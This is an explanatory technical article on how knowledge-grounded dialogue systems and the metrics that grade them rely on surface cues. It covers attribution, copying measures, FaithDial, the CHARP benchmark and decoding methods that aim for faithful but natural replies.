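# Spurious correlations in knowledge-grounded dialogue systems and the attribution of their responses

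## Knowledge-grounded dialogue, attribution and spurious correlation

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system is a computer program that bases its replies in a conversation on a supplied text. The text may be an encyclopedia article, a plot summary or a firm's help pages, and many current chatbots run a search to fetch it for each question. Researchers call this text "knowledge" or "evidence"; "source" covers both. The source gives the system something specific to talk about and lets people check the reply against it. Without one, a language model tends to give replies that would fit any conversation.

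A dialogue system that is given a source does not always use it. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a user who has never been to New York City asks to hear more. The source describes the city's five boroughs and their merger in 1898. GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained on conversations of this kind, replied that New York State has "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas" and is the most populous state in the country. Nothing in the source supports either claim. The example raises the questions of what the model relied on instead and whether an automatic metric, a program that scores responses, would have detected the problem. These questions are easy to confuse because researchers have found the same weakness in both models and metrics, a reliance on surface features of the wording.

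### The task and its datasets

At each turn, the system receives the conversation history (the earlier turns) and a source made up of sentences or passages. Dziri and colleagues require the response to be coherent with the history and supported by some part of the source. A response can fit the conversation but have no support in the source, or repeat the source without addressing what the user said. The task is also more open-ended than question answering, because the user's last turn may not be a question. If it is a remark about their children's hobbies, for example, many different responses would be good, and a grader has no single right answer to compare them with.

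Research in this area repeatedly uses three datasets of conversations between paid online workers. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) contains 22,311 dialogues in which one worker, the "wizard", sees Wikipedia passages before each turn and the other, the "apprentice", sees none. The wizard selects the one sentence that the reply will use, or selects none, and is told not to simply parrot it. The source paired with a response therefore averages only 27 words, by Dziri and colleagues' count.

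In *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) present CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about films. They divided the Wikipedia articles on 30 films into four sections each, one with basic facts and reviews and three with key scenes of about 143 words each. In roughly half of the conversations, only one worker sees the document and tries to talk the other into or out of watching the film, while in the rest both see it. The average source is 215 words long.

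TopicalChat, first published in 2019, is the loosest of the three. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) gave both partners reading sets built from Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from the forum site Reddit and, in most set-ups, a Washington Post article. The two sets could be identical or partly different. The sources average 271 words, and the dataset holds about 11,000 conversations. After each message, the workers marked where its content came from, and they could choose "personal knowledge".

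Two of these datasets used word matching from the start as a practical way to sort large amounts of text, which meant treating shared wording as evidence that the source had been used. Zhou and colleagues graded their conversations with BLEU, a machine translation metric that scores shared word sequences, reasoning that a good conversation uses more of the document. They classed conversations scoring 0.1 or below as low quality. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues needed to give their baseline model one sentence from the reading set, so they chose the one whose words best matched the reply the human had written.

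### Support is not truth

A response is attributable when the source supports all of its content. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether a hearer would accept the statement with "According to" the source in front of it. They deliberately do not assess whether the source is correct, so a response can be attributable but false, or true but not attributable.

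A reply can be true without being supported by its source. For example, if the source only lists New York's five boroughs and the reply adds that the city lies on the Hudson River, the addition is correct but unsupported. Language models readily make such additions because they learned many facts in training. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on questions paired with two versions of a text, one containing the answer and one with the key fact removed or blurred. The prompt told the models to answer only from the text or else reply "I don't know". Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the key fact was missing, and within most model families the larger models did so more often. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, so the rate is best read as an upper limit on how often the models answered from memory. Such answers are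 errors in a system that should report the content of a document, and fact-checking would not detect them because they are true.

Conversely, a reply can be attributable but false only if its source is false. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which the moon is made of marshmallows. A reply that repeats this claim is such a case, while one that corrects it is true but unsupported by the text. Models have trouble with such texts and often fall back on common knowledge when the text contradicts it, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a work on hallucination benchmarks.

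Confusing the two standards can make automatic grading much less accurate. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic graders with people who labeled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not. When the prompt asked whether a short reference answer supported each response, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 answers written by Mistral-7B and missed no errors. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A prompt that asked about factual correctness raised its agreement to 0.62 on the same answers. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so the effect depends on how a given grader interprets a vague instruction.

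Those 144 flags counted as mistakes because the human labels concerned truth. Many of them would have been correct if the labels had concerned support. Support is the standard that matters for a knowledge-grounded dialogue system, and Valjakka and colleagues accept this for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

Dialogue needs one more category, because much of what people say in conversation makes no claim. Dziri and colleagues sort responses under three labels:

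- **Attributable:** the source fully supports all the information in the response.
- **Unsupported:** at least some of the information has no backing in the source, whether or not it is true in the world. Many papers call this a hallucination.
- **Generic:** the response conveys no new information, as in "I don't know about that" or "What else do you know about Zuckerberg?"

A single unsupported detail is enough to give a reply the middle label, which covers contradictions of the source, relevant additions, personal stories and off-topic replies. In a pilot study, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate contradictions, hallucinations and off-topic replies, but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define. The generic label exists because admitting ignorance is better than inventing a fact, and a metric should distinguish between them.

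In one of their unsupported examples, the source mentions that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and also gives the number of *Pokémon* episodes. The system replies that *Pokémon* "was created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin", a claim the source doesn't support, although it contains both names.

### Spurious correlation in the model and in the metric

A spurious correlation is a link between a surface feature and the right answer that holds in the data at hand but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that identifies cows by detecting grass. It can do well because cows stand on grass in most photographs, but it fails on a cow on a beach. The problem shows up only in photographs where detecting grass and detecting cows give different answers, so testing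 on more photographs from the same collection, where the answers match, would not expose it.

A language model can learn to use a spurious cue in the question, rather than the source text, to decide whether to answer. Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained models to do this. They rewarded models for answering when the text contained the answer and for abstaining when it did not. In one version of the training data, every answerable question required combining several facts and every unanswerable question asked about a single fact, so a model could choose correctly without checking the text. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 62% of single-fact questions whose text did contain the answer, up from 6%. With the two question types swapped, it abstained on 96% of answerable multi-fact questions, up from 6.5%. When the training data instead paired every question with both a text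 that contained the answer and one that did not, the rates were 8% and 11%. The effect varied by model. It was much smaller in Qwen3-4B, which abstained on fewer answerable multi-fact questions after the swapped training than before.

A metric can also learn or embody such a rule. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) imagine testing a metric for the quality of dialogue responses on a set in which every response is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would agree with human judges almost perfectly on this set, but it would be of little use on a set of well-formed responses, only some of which are relevant.

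Both the dialogue model and the metric that grades it may rely on surface cues, but evidence that one does is not evidence that the other does. If a system scores low on a metric that favours copied words, it may be ignoring its source or paraphrasing it well. Similarly, when people find that a system is answering from memory, their finding does not show whether any particular metric would have detected it.

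To test a model, researchers change the source or the history and check whether the response changes as it should. To test a metric, they score responses that people have already labelled and check whether the scores follow the labels or the wording. Faults in models and metrics can reinforce each other, since developers who use a metric that favours copying to choose between systems will tend to end up with systems that copy. Each step in this process still needs separate evidence.

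### Metrics, and two measures of copying

Most metrics for this task compare the response with the source. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 count shared words or word sequences. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore represent the meaning of both texts as lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are, so "film" and "movie" can count as near matches. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the response, look for the answers in the source and compare the results. Entailment classifiers predict whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Language-model judges, the newest type, are general models prompted to assess the response. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) first disqualifies responses that do not do what the user asked, then combines several judges' verdicts on whether a long response stays within a document. Its successor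 in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same prompts but updates the judge models, so a difference between a system's old and new scores may come from the judges.

To find out whether any of these metrics mistakes copying for support, one needs a measure of copying alone. The usual two come from news summaries. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, wanted to describe how far a summary is extractive, meaning that it reuses the wording of the article, or abstractive, meaning that it restates the content in other words. Their procedure walks through the summary from the first word. At each position it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also appears in the article. If it finds one, it marks the run as copied and jumps past it; if not, it marks the single word as new and moves on. Applied to dialogue, with f standing for each copied run, |f| for its length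 in words and |y| for the length of the response:

coverage = Σ|f| / |y|

density = Σ|f|² / |y|

Coverage is the share of the response's words that lie in copied runs. Density is the sum of the squared run lengths divided by the number of words in the response. This equals the average length of the run each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has coverage 0.7 and density (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the same seven words were copied in runs of one word each, coverage would still be 0.7 but density would fall to 0.7. Unlike coverage, density can exceed 1, and it equals the response's length in words when the whole response is copied in one run.

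This example has three responses and one source, the 14-word sentence "The five boroughs of New York were consolidated into a single city in 1898".

| Response | Label | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source sentence, word for word | attributable | 14/14 = 1.00 | 196/14 = 14.0 |
| The same sentence with 1989 in place of 1898 | unsupported | 13/14 = 0.93 | 169/14 = 12.1 |
| "New York became one city near the end of the nineteenth century" | attributable | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

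In the second response, the first 13 words form a single run, and 13 squared is 169. Ignoring capitalization, the third contains one run of two words, "New York", and four single words, "city", "the", "of" and a second "the". The squares add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. Three of the six matching words are "the" or "of", which would appear in a response about almost anything.

The response with the wrong date scores about eighteen times as high on density as the correct paraphrase. No cut-off on either measure could accept the paraphrase and reject the one with the wrong date. Over a large collection of responses, the same measures may still agree fairly well with human judgement, because text that copies more of its source is generally more likely to be faithful to it.

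## What training conversations teach: Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial and CHARP

A dialogue model trained on human conversations learns to reply as the people in them did. If those people often ignored the source, the model probably will too. For several years, researchers trained models on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat and tried to fix unsupported output by changing the models, without checking how well the sources supported the human replies.

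### An audit of the human replies

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) made that check in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. Two students with a background in linguistics read 200 randomly chosen training responses from each dataset alongside their sources. They used the labels attributable, unsupported and generic, and recorded whether unsupported responses were wholly or only partly so. They also separated out "uncooperative" responses, which the source supports but which do not fit the conversation. In one example, a user who can't find a job and is thinking of going back to school to become a counselor asks what the wizard does, and the wizard replies with a definition of marketing.

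The two students agreed closely (0.83 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They found 62.0% of the human responses in Wizard of Wikipedia unsupported, and most of these combined supported content with an unsupported remark. The figures were 66.5% for CMU-DoG and 63.9% for TopicalChat, where most of the unsupported responses had no supported content. Four screened crowd workers then labelled 4,000 more responses from Wizard of Wikipedia and found 74.4% of them unsupported.

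Many of the unsupported responses don't reflect badly on the people who wrote them. About half of those in Wizard of Wikipedia, and somewhat more in the other two datasets, disclosed a personal opinion, feeling or experience, as people normally do in conversation. These responses become a problem when someone uses them to train a program that has no experiences and is meant to say only what a text supports.

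Dziri and colleagues then trained several models on each dataset and had the same two students label 200 test responses from each. GPT-2's rate of unsupported replies was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than the human rate on all three datasets. When asked about cinematography, for example, it answered that it had "been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now". DoHA, which reads the source and the history through separate mechanisms, also exceeded the human rate on all three. But with samples of 200, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance, and DoHA's increase is larger than that only on TopicalChat (78.0% against 63.9%).

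The paper offers several guesses about why a model would do worse than its own training data. Training forces a model to give some probability to every human reply, including the odd ones. Early mistakes in a reply can lead to later ones, because each new word depends on the words before it. Choosing words partly at random may let in unlikely claims, and the model may keep habits from the internet text it was first trained on. The researchers left all of these for later work. The amplification is well documented, at least for GPT-2, but its cause is still unknown.

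### CTRL-DIALOG and its control tags

The audit also included a model built to avoid this problem. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, had found that 44% of the training responses in Wizard of Wikipedia were in the first person. An entailment classifier classified only 23% as following from their source. Training only on the good responses would have discarded most of the data. Their method, which later work calls CTRL or CTRL-DIALOG, keeps all the data but labels each response by type for the model.

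Before training, a program attaches three tags to each example, based on the human response:

- **Voice:** whether the response contains a first-person singular pronoun, according to a word list.
- **Word overlap:** whether the share of the response's words that also occur in the source falls in the top, middle or bottom third of the training data.
- **Entailment:** whether a classifier trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, predicts that the response follows from the source. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as no.

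The tags come at the start of the model's input, so during training the model learns which kind of response goes with which tags. When the model is in use, there is no human response for the tags to describe, so the researchers always set them to no first person, high overlap and entailed. They also tried sampling up to ten replies until one passed all three tests. This requires no retraining, but it worked less well on its own.

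Of the three tags, only the entailment tag is meant to capture support. The other two are surface cues. The voice tag is set by searching for words like "I" and "my". The overlap tag measures almost the same quantity as coverage, and Rashkin and colleagues warn that dropping the word "not" from a sentence can leave the overlap high while changing the meaning.

The surface tags still raised the share of replies that the classifier judged entailed. For the language model T5, the voice tag alone raised it from 44% to 65%, and the overlap tag alone raised it to 61%. The voice tag helps because people in these conversations who avoided "I" were usually passing on what they had read, though avoiding "I" does not itself make a sentence follow from a source. The researchers deliberately used a correlation that holds in this data.

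CTRL-DIALOG may not work as well on other datasets. In the audit, it cut unsupported replies to 36.0% on Wizard of Wikipedia, far below the human rate, but its rates on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat were 67.0% and 65.2%, about the same as the humans'. Those two datasets also have much longer sources, which could explain the difference, as could the tags.

There was a second cost, visible in the labels for Wizard of Wikipedia:

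| Replies written by | Unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL-DIALOG | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

CTRL-DIALOG was easily the best of the four on support alone. But about two thirds of its supported replies did not fit the conversation, and most of these copied all or large pieces of the source. Its share of replies that were both supported and cooperative was lower than the humans' share.

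Rashkin and colleagues had found the same trade-off but considered it slight. Their raters scored 100 replies per model from 1 to 5, and the tags raised T5's faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 while lowering its relevance only from 4.84 to 4.66. The audit differed in several ways that could explain the gap. It used GPT-2 rather than T5, sorted replies into categories rather than scoring them, and relied on a reimplementation because the original code was not public.

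Two examples in the original paper show how the tags affect a conversation. In one, a user says they have no sense of balance and find even a bicycle hard. The untagged GPT-2 sympathizes, with no basis in the source, while the tagged version tells the user that people also use unicycles for something like mountain biking. In the other, the source names Michael Boehm as the creator of the George Foreman grill, and the user asks whether Foreman invented it. The tagged model answers "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Six consecutive words of the ten come from the source, but the answer is wrong. The untagged model made the same mistake, so the tags neither caused nor prevented it.

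### FaithDial: rewriting the wizard

If the human replies are the problem, one can also change them. For *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired ten trained crowd workers to edit Wizard of Wikipedia instead of collecting new conversations. They chose that dataset because its sources are short and relatively few of its responses were wholly unsupported, which left more usable material. The edited dataset has 5,649 dialogues with 50,761 turns.

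FaithDial classed 79.1% of the original wizard responses as hallucinated or uncooperative and 20.9% as faithful. To correct the faulty responses, workers replaced unsupported content with content from the source, added something from the source to generic remarks, and made uncooperative replies fit what the user had said. They had to paraphrase, and an automatic check stopped them from pasting in pieces of the source. The wizard was now to speak as a bot with no personal life. If the source did not answer the user's question, the bot was to admit that it did not know and then present the source in an engaging way.

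In one dialogue, the user would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The source is a definition of surfing. In the original reply, the wizard "absolutely" loves to surf. In the edited reply, it says that a virtual bot can't surf, says it is sorry about the sharks, and asks whether the user knew that a surfer rides the forward or deep face of a wave. The user's next message originally asked where the wizard likes to surf, which no longer made sense, so the workers rewrote it too. They changed 28.1% of the user turns in this way.

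Three new workers checked 500 of the edited responses and judged 94.4% faithful. The rewriting also reduced copying in long runs, as density fell while coverage stayed about the same as in the original dataset.

Dziri and colleagues also used the workers' labels and rewritten responses to train a classifier, which they call the critic, to classify responses as faithful or unfaithful to their source. The negative examples were 14,000 original responses labelled as hallucinations, and the 20,000 positive examples were the faithful originals and the rewritten responses. The critic takes the source and the response as input, but not the conversation history.

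The critic reached 86.5% accuracy on test pairs from the same collection. Every negative example is an ordinary crowd worker's reply from 2018, whereas many of the positives come from ten people who followed the same instructions and used phrases such as "I'm a bot", so a classifier could get part of its accuracy from recognizing the rewriters' style. Testing on more of the same data would not reveal this. However, the critic also beat a general entailment classifier on BEGIN, a separate collection of labelled model replies (71.6% against 61.1%), so it must have learned more than the rewriters' style.

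### Low rates from the critic, higher ones from people

The critic flagged far fewer replies as unsupported when models were trained on FaithDial. On the FaithDial test set, it flagged 60.1% of replies from a GPT-2 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.8% from one trained on FaithDial. For T5, the rate fell from 46.5% to 4.3%, and to 1.4% with an extra training term that teaches the model to prefer a faithful reply to altered versions of it.

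Human raters also saw a large improvement, but they found more unsupported content than the critic did. They found it in 55.8% of the replies from T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and in 23.2% after training on FaithDial. Even the model with the extra term had 19.9%. The critic's rate was about nine points below the human rate for the model trained on the old data and about nineteen points below for the model trained on the new. This wider gap would be expected if the critic's score partly depends on the rewriters' manner, since a model trained on their replies picks up the same manner. Whether or not that explanation is right, a rate of 1.4% from this critic does not mean that 98.6% of the replies are supported.

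The evidence for the improvement is strong. Raters also scored replies on a scale from 1 to 4, and T5's cooperativeness rose from 2.97 to 3.63 when it was trained on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia. Its replies also became more engaging and more abstractive. On 200 questions that the source could not answer, the best FaithDial model responded appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with a method for filtering noisy examples. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial gave fewer unsupported replies (41.0%) than T5 trained on TopicalChat itself (71.4%), though it was less cooperative.

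Later work lowered the critic's figure again. By 2023 it was down to 0.3% on FaithDial for FLAN-base, a version of T5 further trained on many written instructions, so the problem looked solved by this measure.

### Answering without seeing the question

In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) suspected that these models had learned a shortcut. The source in FaithDial is nearly always one sentence, and the right response nearly always paraphrases it, so a model could do well by rewording that sentence without using the conversation.

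In their first test, they trained GODEL-base, a T5 model with extra training on dialogue, on full FaithDial conversations, then tested it with fewer and fewer turns of history. BLEU here compares the model's reply with the human reference reply, and the last column measures how similar in meaning the reply is to the source.

| History available at test time | BLEU | Critic: unsupported | Similarity to source |
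|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 15.5 | 0.3% | 80.5 |
| Last three turns | 15.3 | 0.4% | 79.9 |
| Last two turns | 15.1 | 0.3% | 80.6 |
| Last turn only | 14.3 | 0.3% | 81.1 |
| None | 13.1 | 0.0% | 82.1 |

In the bottom row, the model's input leaves out what the user has just said. Yet the model loses only 2.4 BLEU points compared with the full history, and its faithfulness score from the critic rises to a perfect score. The benchmark therefore does too little to test whether a model responds to the user.

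The experiment's implications for the model are less clear. Removing the history lowered an already low score by 2.4 points, or about 15%, and half of that loss came from removing the user's last message. The history was therefore contributing something, although Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the model ignores it. Also, if most FaithDial responses are paraphrases of the source, even a model that uses the history carefully would lose little without it. Questions whose answers depend on the history are needed to determine whether the model fails to use it or the test doesn't require it.

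### How CHARP works

CHARP (Conversation History AwaReness Probing) supplies such questions. It consists of 2,160 examples in two matching halves. Four hired annotators started from 1,080 examples in FaithDial's validation set, working at about eight examples an hour. They rewrote each source to contain two facts in at most 30 words, one that answers the user's question and one that distracts from it. They also wrote a reference reply with a single correct answer.

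The halves differ only in the user's last message, which depends on something earlier in the conversation in the hard version and stands on its own in the easy one. In the paper's example, a user has mentioned that red is their favorite color. The hard question asks which fruit has the same color as the user's favorite, and the easy one asks which fruit is typically red, so both have the same right answer. A model that does well on the easy question and badly on the hard one is therefore having trouble with the history. Other hard questions also need a small inference, for instance that Paris is in France or that a pie is a kind of pastry.

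Suppose the source for the fruit question reads "Limes and kiwis are typically green, while strawberries and cherries are typically red". This wording is invented for illustration, but the table uses the human raters' categories.

| Reply | Raters' category | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Strawberries and cherries are red." | correct | yes |
| "Limes and kiwis are green, and strawberries and cherries are red." | repeats the whole source | yes |
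| "Limes and kiwis are typically green." | repeats the irrelevant part | yes |
| "I'm not sure, but did you know that limes are green?" | claims ignorance, then repeats the source | yes |
| "Strawberries and cherries are typically green." | mixes up the two facts | no |
| "Strawberries are red and full of vitamin C." | answers but adds information | no |

The source fully supports three of the five bad replies. A metric that compares only the reply with the source cannot identify these three as bad, however accurate the comparison.

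Judged by automatic scores, the FaithDial models seemed to have little difficulty with CHARP. FLAN-base had a BLEU score of 22.8 on the easy half and 22.0 on the hard half, and the critic flagged fewer than 2% of its replies on either half. But human raters found only 23% of its easy replies and 10% of its hard replies correct. For GODEL-base, the figures were 21% and 13%.

The critic cannot detect most of these errors. Both models repeated either the whole source or only its irrelevant part in about two thirds of their replies, and they almost never added outside information. A smaller group of errors comes directly from FaithDial's instructions to its editors. On the hard questions, 12% to 14% of the replies began with a statement of not knowing and then presented the source, although it contained the answer.

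The critic flagged 16.0% of the reference replies as unsupported, compared with 0.6% of GODEL-base's replies on the hard questions. Yet people had written the reference replies to be correct, while GODEL-base was wrong 87% of the time. Part of the reason may be that a good answer to a hard question can draw on the conversation history ("the same color as your favorite"), which the critic never receives. A good answer also leaves out half of the source, so it resembles the source less than a full copy does. Ghaddar and colleagues argue that the critic is too sensitive to shared words.

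That last criticism is plausible but not fully proved. For Mixtral, a larger model with no FaithDial training, the critic flagged about 16% of the CHARP replies, while human raters put 18% to 20% of them in the categories for added information and for severe errors. The two rates are also close for ChatGPT. The critic may not have flagged the same replies as the raters, but the similar totals suggest that it is a reasonable rough measure of invented content, though it doesn't measure whether a reply answers the question.

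### What FaithDial training did to the models

To test whether FaithDial caused the poor results, Ghaddar and colleagues compared the models trained on it with models that had only received instructions and three examples in a prompt. The table gives the human ratings for the easy and hard halves but leaves out the two smaller categories, false claims of ignorance and mixed-up facts.

| Model | Correct | Whole source | Irrelevant part | Added information | Other severe error |
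|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base, trained | 23% / 10% | 49% / 49% | 20% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| GODEL-base, trained | 21% / 13% | 34% / 36% | 32% / 31% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained | 36% / 27% | 32% / 35% | 20% / 19% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 26% / 13% | 12% / 9% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 37% | 21% / 32% |
| Mixtral, prompted | 71% / 64% | 4% / 7% | 1% / 2% | 18% / 14% | 2% / 4% |
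| ChatGPT, prompted | 66% / 56% | 3% / 6% | 0% / 1% | 18% / 13% | 6% / 12% |

The prompted Mixtral and ChatGPT did far better than any model trained on FaithDial, though they added more information. Their success shows that the CHARP questions are answerable and that a model can answer them without copying. It does not show how training on FaithDial affects a given model, because Mixtral and ChatGPT are much more capable than FLAN-base and there is no Mixtral trained on FaithDial to compare with. The three examples in the prompts also came from FaithDial's training set.

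Only Llama-2-7B was tested both with and without FaithDial training. With training, its correct answers rose from 26% to 36% on the easy half and from 13% to 27% on the hard half, but the kind of mistake it made changed most. Before training, over half of its replies added information or went severely wrong. Training almost eliminated these errors but apparently also led the model to recite, since over half of its replies then repeated the whole source or the wrong part of it.

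The paper nevertheless concludes, with "high probability", that training on FaithDial makes models lose the ability to take the conversation into account. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. If the training mainly damaged the use of earlier turns, the trained models' scores should fall much further than the prompted models' between the easy and hard halves, but all six models fall by 7 to 13 points. The proportional losses show no consistent pattern either. FLAN-base loses more than half of its correct answers and Mixtral a tenth, but Llama-2-7B loses half when prompted and only a quarter when trained.

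The small trained models' results on the easy half are harder to explain. They get fewer than a quarter of the questions right, even though each question can be understood without the earlier turns. Ghaddar and colleagues wrote in advance that poor results on the easy half would point to a mismatch between CHARP and the training data, and this seems to be the best explanation. FaithDial models learned from sources that a person had already picked for the turn, where using the whole sentence is usually right, so they never had to choose which part to use. In CHARP's sources, half the content is a distractor.

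The seriousness of the failure also depends on how strictly one judges it. The most common error is repeating the whole source, which gives the user the answer along with a fact they did not ask for. This is clumsy but not much of a burden when the source is 30 words long, though it would be useless with a ten-page document. Repeating only the irrelevant part, as GODEL-base did in nearly a third of its replies, is a failure regardless of the source's length.

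By every available measure, FaithDial achieved its aim of reducing invented content. In CHARP's human ratings, the trained models' replies contained close to zero added information. FaithDial's own raters also found that replies became more cooperative. The problem arose later, when lowering the critic's score became the target. A model can lower that score by paying less attention to the user, and the score doesn't show when this has happened.

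CHARP includes a possible replacement for the critic, in which GPT-4-turbo reads the history, the source, the reference reply and the reply being judged, then chooses among the raters' categories. Its agreement with the human raters was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The reference reply makes the task much easier, but a system in use has no reference reply.

### Faithful replies that still sound like conversation

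More recent work has tried to get faithful replies without the recitation. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, leave the training data alone and change how a model picks its words. Their method, Collaborative Decoding or CoDe, rests on the observation that models copy when the source is in front of them and talk more naturally, but invent more, when it is not. So the model predicts each next word twice, once with the source and the conversation and once with the conversation alone. CoDe then blends the two sets of scores:

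blended score = α × (score with source) + (1 − α) × (score without source)

The weight α is recalculated for every word:

α = δC₁ / (C₀ + δC₁)

C₁ is the model's confidence with the source and C₀ its confidence without it. Confidence is high when one word has a large probability and the rest is not spread thinly over many others. The factor δ grows as the two predictions diverge, on the assumption that divergence indicates a conflict between the source and the model's stored knowledge. When C₁ and C₀ are equal, the setting that worked best in the paper makes α 0.75 for identical predictions and higher as they diverge, so the prediction with the source always counts for more than the one without it. A second step re-ranks the top candidate words, favoring those that resemble words in the source or to which the source contributed strongly through the model's attention.

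On FaithDial, CoDe raised the share of Llama-2-7B-chat's replies that a separate judging model considered faithful to 90.8%, from 86.9% when the model always chose its most likely next word. An older method that amplifies the source's influence was almost as faithful (90.4%) but copied much more. Five human annotators compared replies to 200 examples and preferred CoDe's for naturalness about one and a half times as often as they preferred the most-likely-word replies. The gain in faithfulness was smaller for Qwen-2.5-14B, a stronger model, which rose from 91.9% to 92.6%.

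Yang and colleagues measure creative use of the source as coverage divided by the square root of density. This rewards replies that borrow words without borrowing sentences, but it doesn't measure whether the source supports the reply. If a reply of n words contains a single copied run, the run's length cancels out and the score is 1/√n. The exact copy in the earlier New York example and the version with the wrong date both get 0.27, and the correct paraphrase gets 0.61. By this measure, CoDe copied about as much as the top-word method (29.9 against 30.0, with scores multiplied by 100), but it was more faithful.

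CoDe was not tested on CHARP, and its results do not settle the question CHARP raised. One of CoDe's three faithfulness scores comes from FaithDial's critic, which ignores the conversation history. Its coherence score compares the overall meaning of the conversation and the reply, so a remark about limes would score quite well in a conversation about fruit. Even so, that score rose only from 57.3 to 57.6.

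In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied models that describe images, but they also tested their method on FaithDial. The method edits a model's weights to weaken internal patterns associated with hallucination. They evaluated the responses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as the critic. Claude's prompt required each factual claim to be supported by either the source or the conversation history, and it expressly allowed responses to refer back to things already discussed.

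The choice of judge greatly affected the results. The share of replies judged unsupported fell from 92% to 74% after the edit when the critic was the judge, and from 93% to 50% when Claude was. On the full test set, the critic's figure fell from 85.9% to 75.4%. The new rule about the history may explain some of the difference between the judges, but they differ in many other ways. Claude is a far stronger model, and Ali and colleagues also showed it the reference reply.

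The wider rule fixes one of the faults that CHARP exposed. A reply that says strawberries match the user's favorite color no longer counts as unsupported just because the source doesn't mention the user. But the rule also loosens the standard for support, because if the system repeats a false statement the user made earlier, that statement now counts as supported. The rule doesn't fix the other fault, which is that a reply can count as faithful without answering the question. If someone asks about red fruit, "Limes and kiwis are typically green" is still a faithful reply.

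## Chatbots that answer from retrieved documents

FaithDial's models learned from single sentences that a person had already picked out, but most chatbots that answer from documents now have to find their own source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks passages from a large collection, and a language model writes a reply based on them. A typical system first rewrites the user's last message so that it makes sense on its own. If the user has been asking about Apple and then types "its address?", the rewritten query has to name the company. The system then fetches the best-matching passages, often re-sorts them with a second model, and puts the top five or ten in the prompt.

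Retrieval gives the system more ways to go wrong. Some of the passages may be irrelevant, and the collection may not contain an answer, in which case the system should respond that it has none. Wrong answers are also harder to diagnose, because the search may have missed the right passage or the model may have misread the question, and neither fault involves surface cues. To show that a model is responding to something other than the content of its source, an experiment has to control which documents the model receives.

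### One passage in several forms

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, gave models the same passage in different forms. Their framework, SURE, changes five kinds of feature:

| Feature | New versions of the passage |
|---|---|
| Style | simpler wording, or formal academic wording |
| Origin | a paraphrase by Llama-3.1-70B, or by the model under test |
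| Sentence order | reversed, shuffled, or in the order a language model prefers |
| Format | JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown |
| Metadata | a date before or after the model's knowledge ends, or an invented Wikipedia or Twitter link |

The researchers took 1,000 general-knowledge questions, half of which the small model Mistral-7B could answer from memory, and paired each with 100 Wikipedia passages. They gave the model one passage at a time and prompted it to extract a very short answer, or to reply "NO-RES" if the passage did not contain one.

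The researchers used two checks to try to preserve the meaning. They kept a pair only if a language model judged that the original passage and the new version entailed each other. A text search then checked that the new version contained the correct answer if and only if the original did. About a fifth of the style rewrites failed these checks, but hardly any of the format changes did. The checks are less convincing for changes to sentence order and metadata. Reversing the sentences can make "he" refer to the wrong person, and a reader might reasonably trust a passage less if it came from Twitter.

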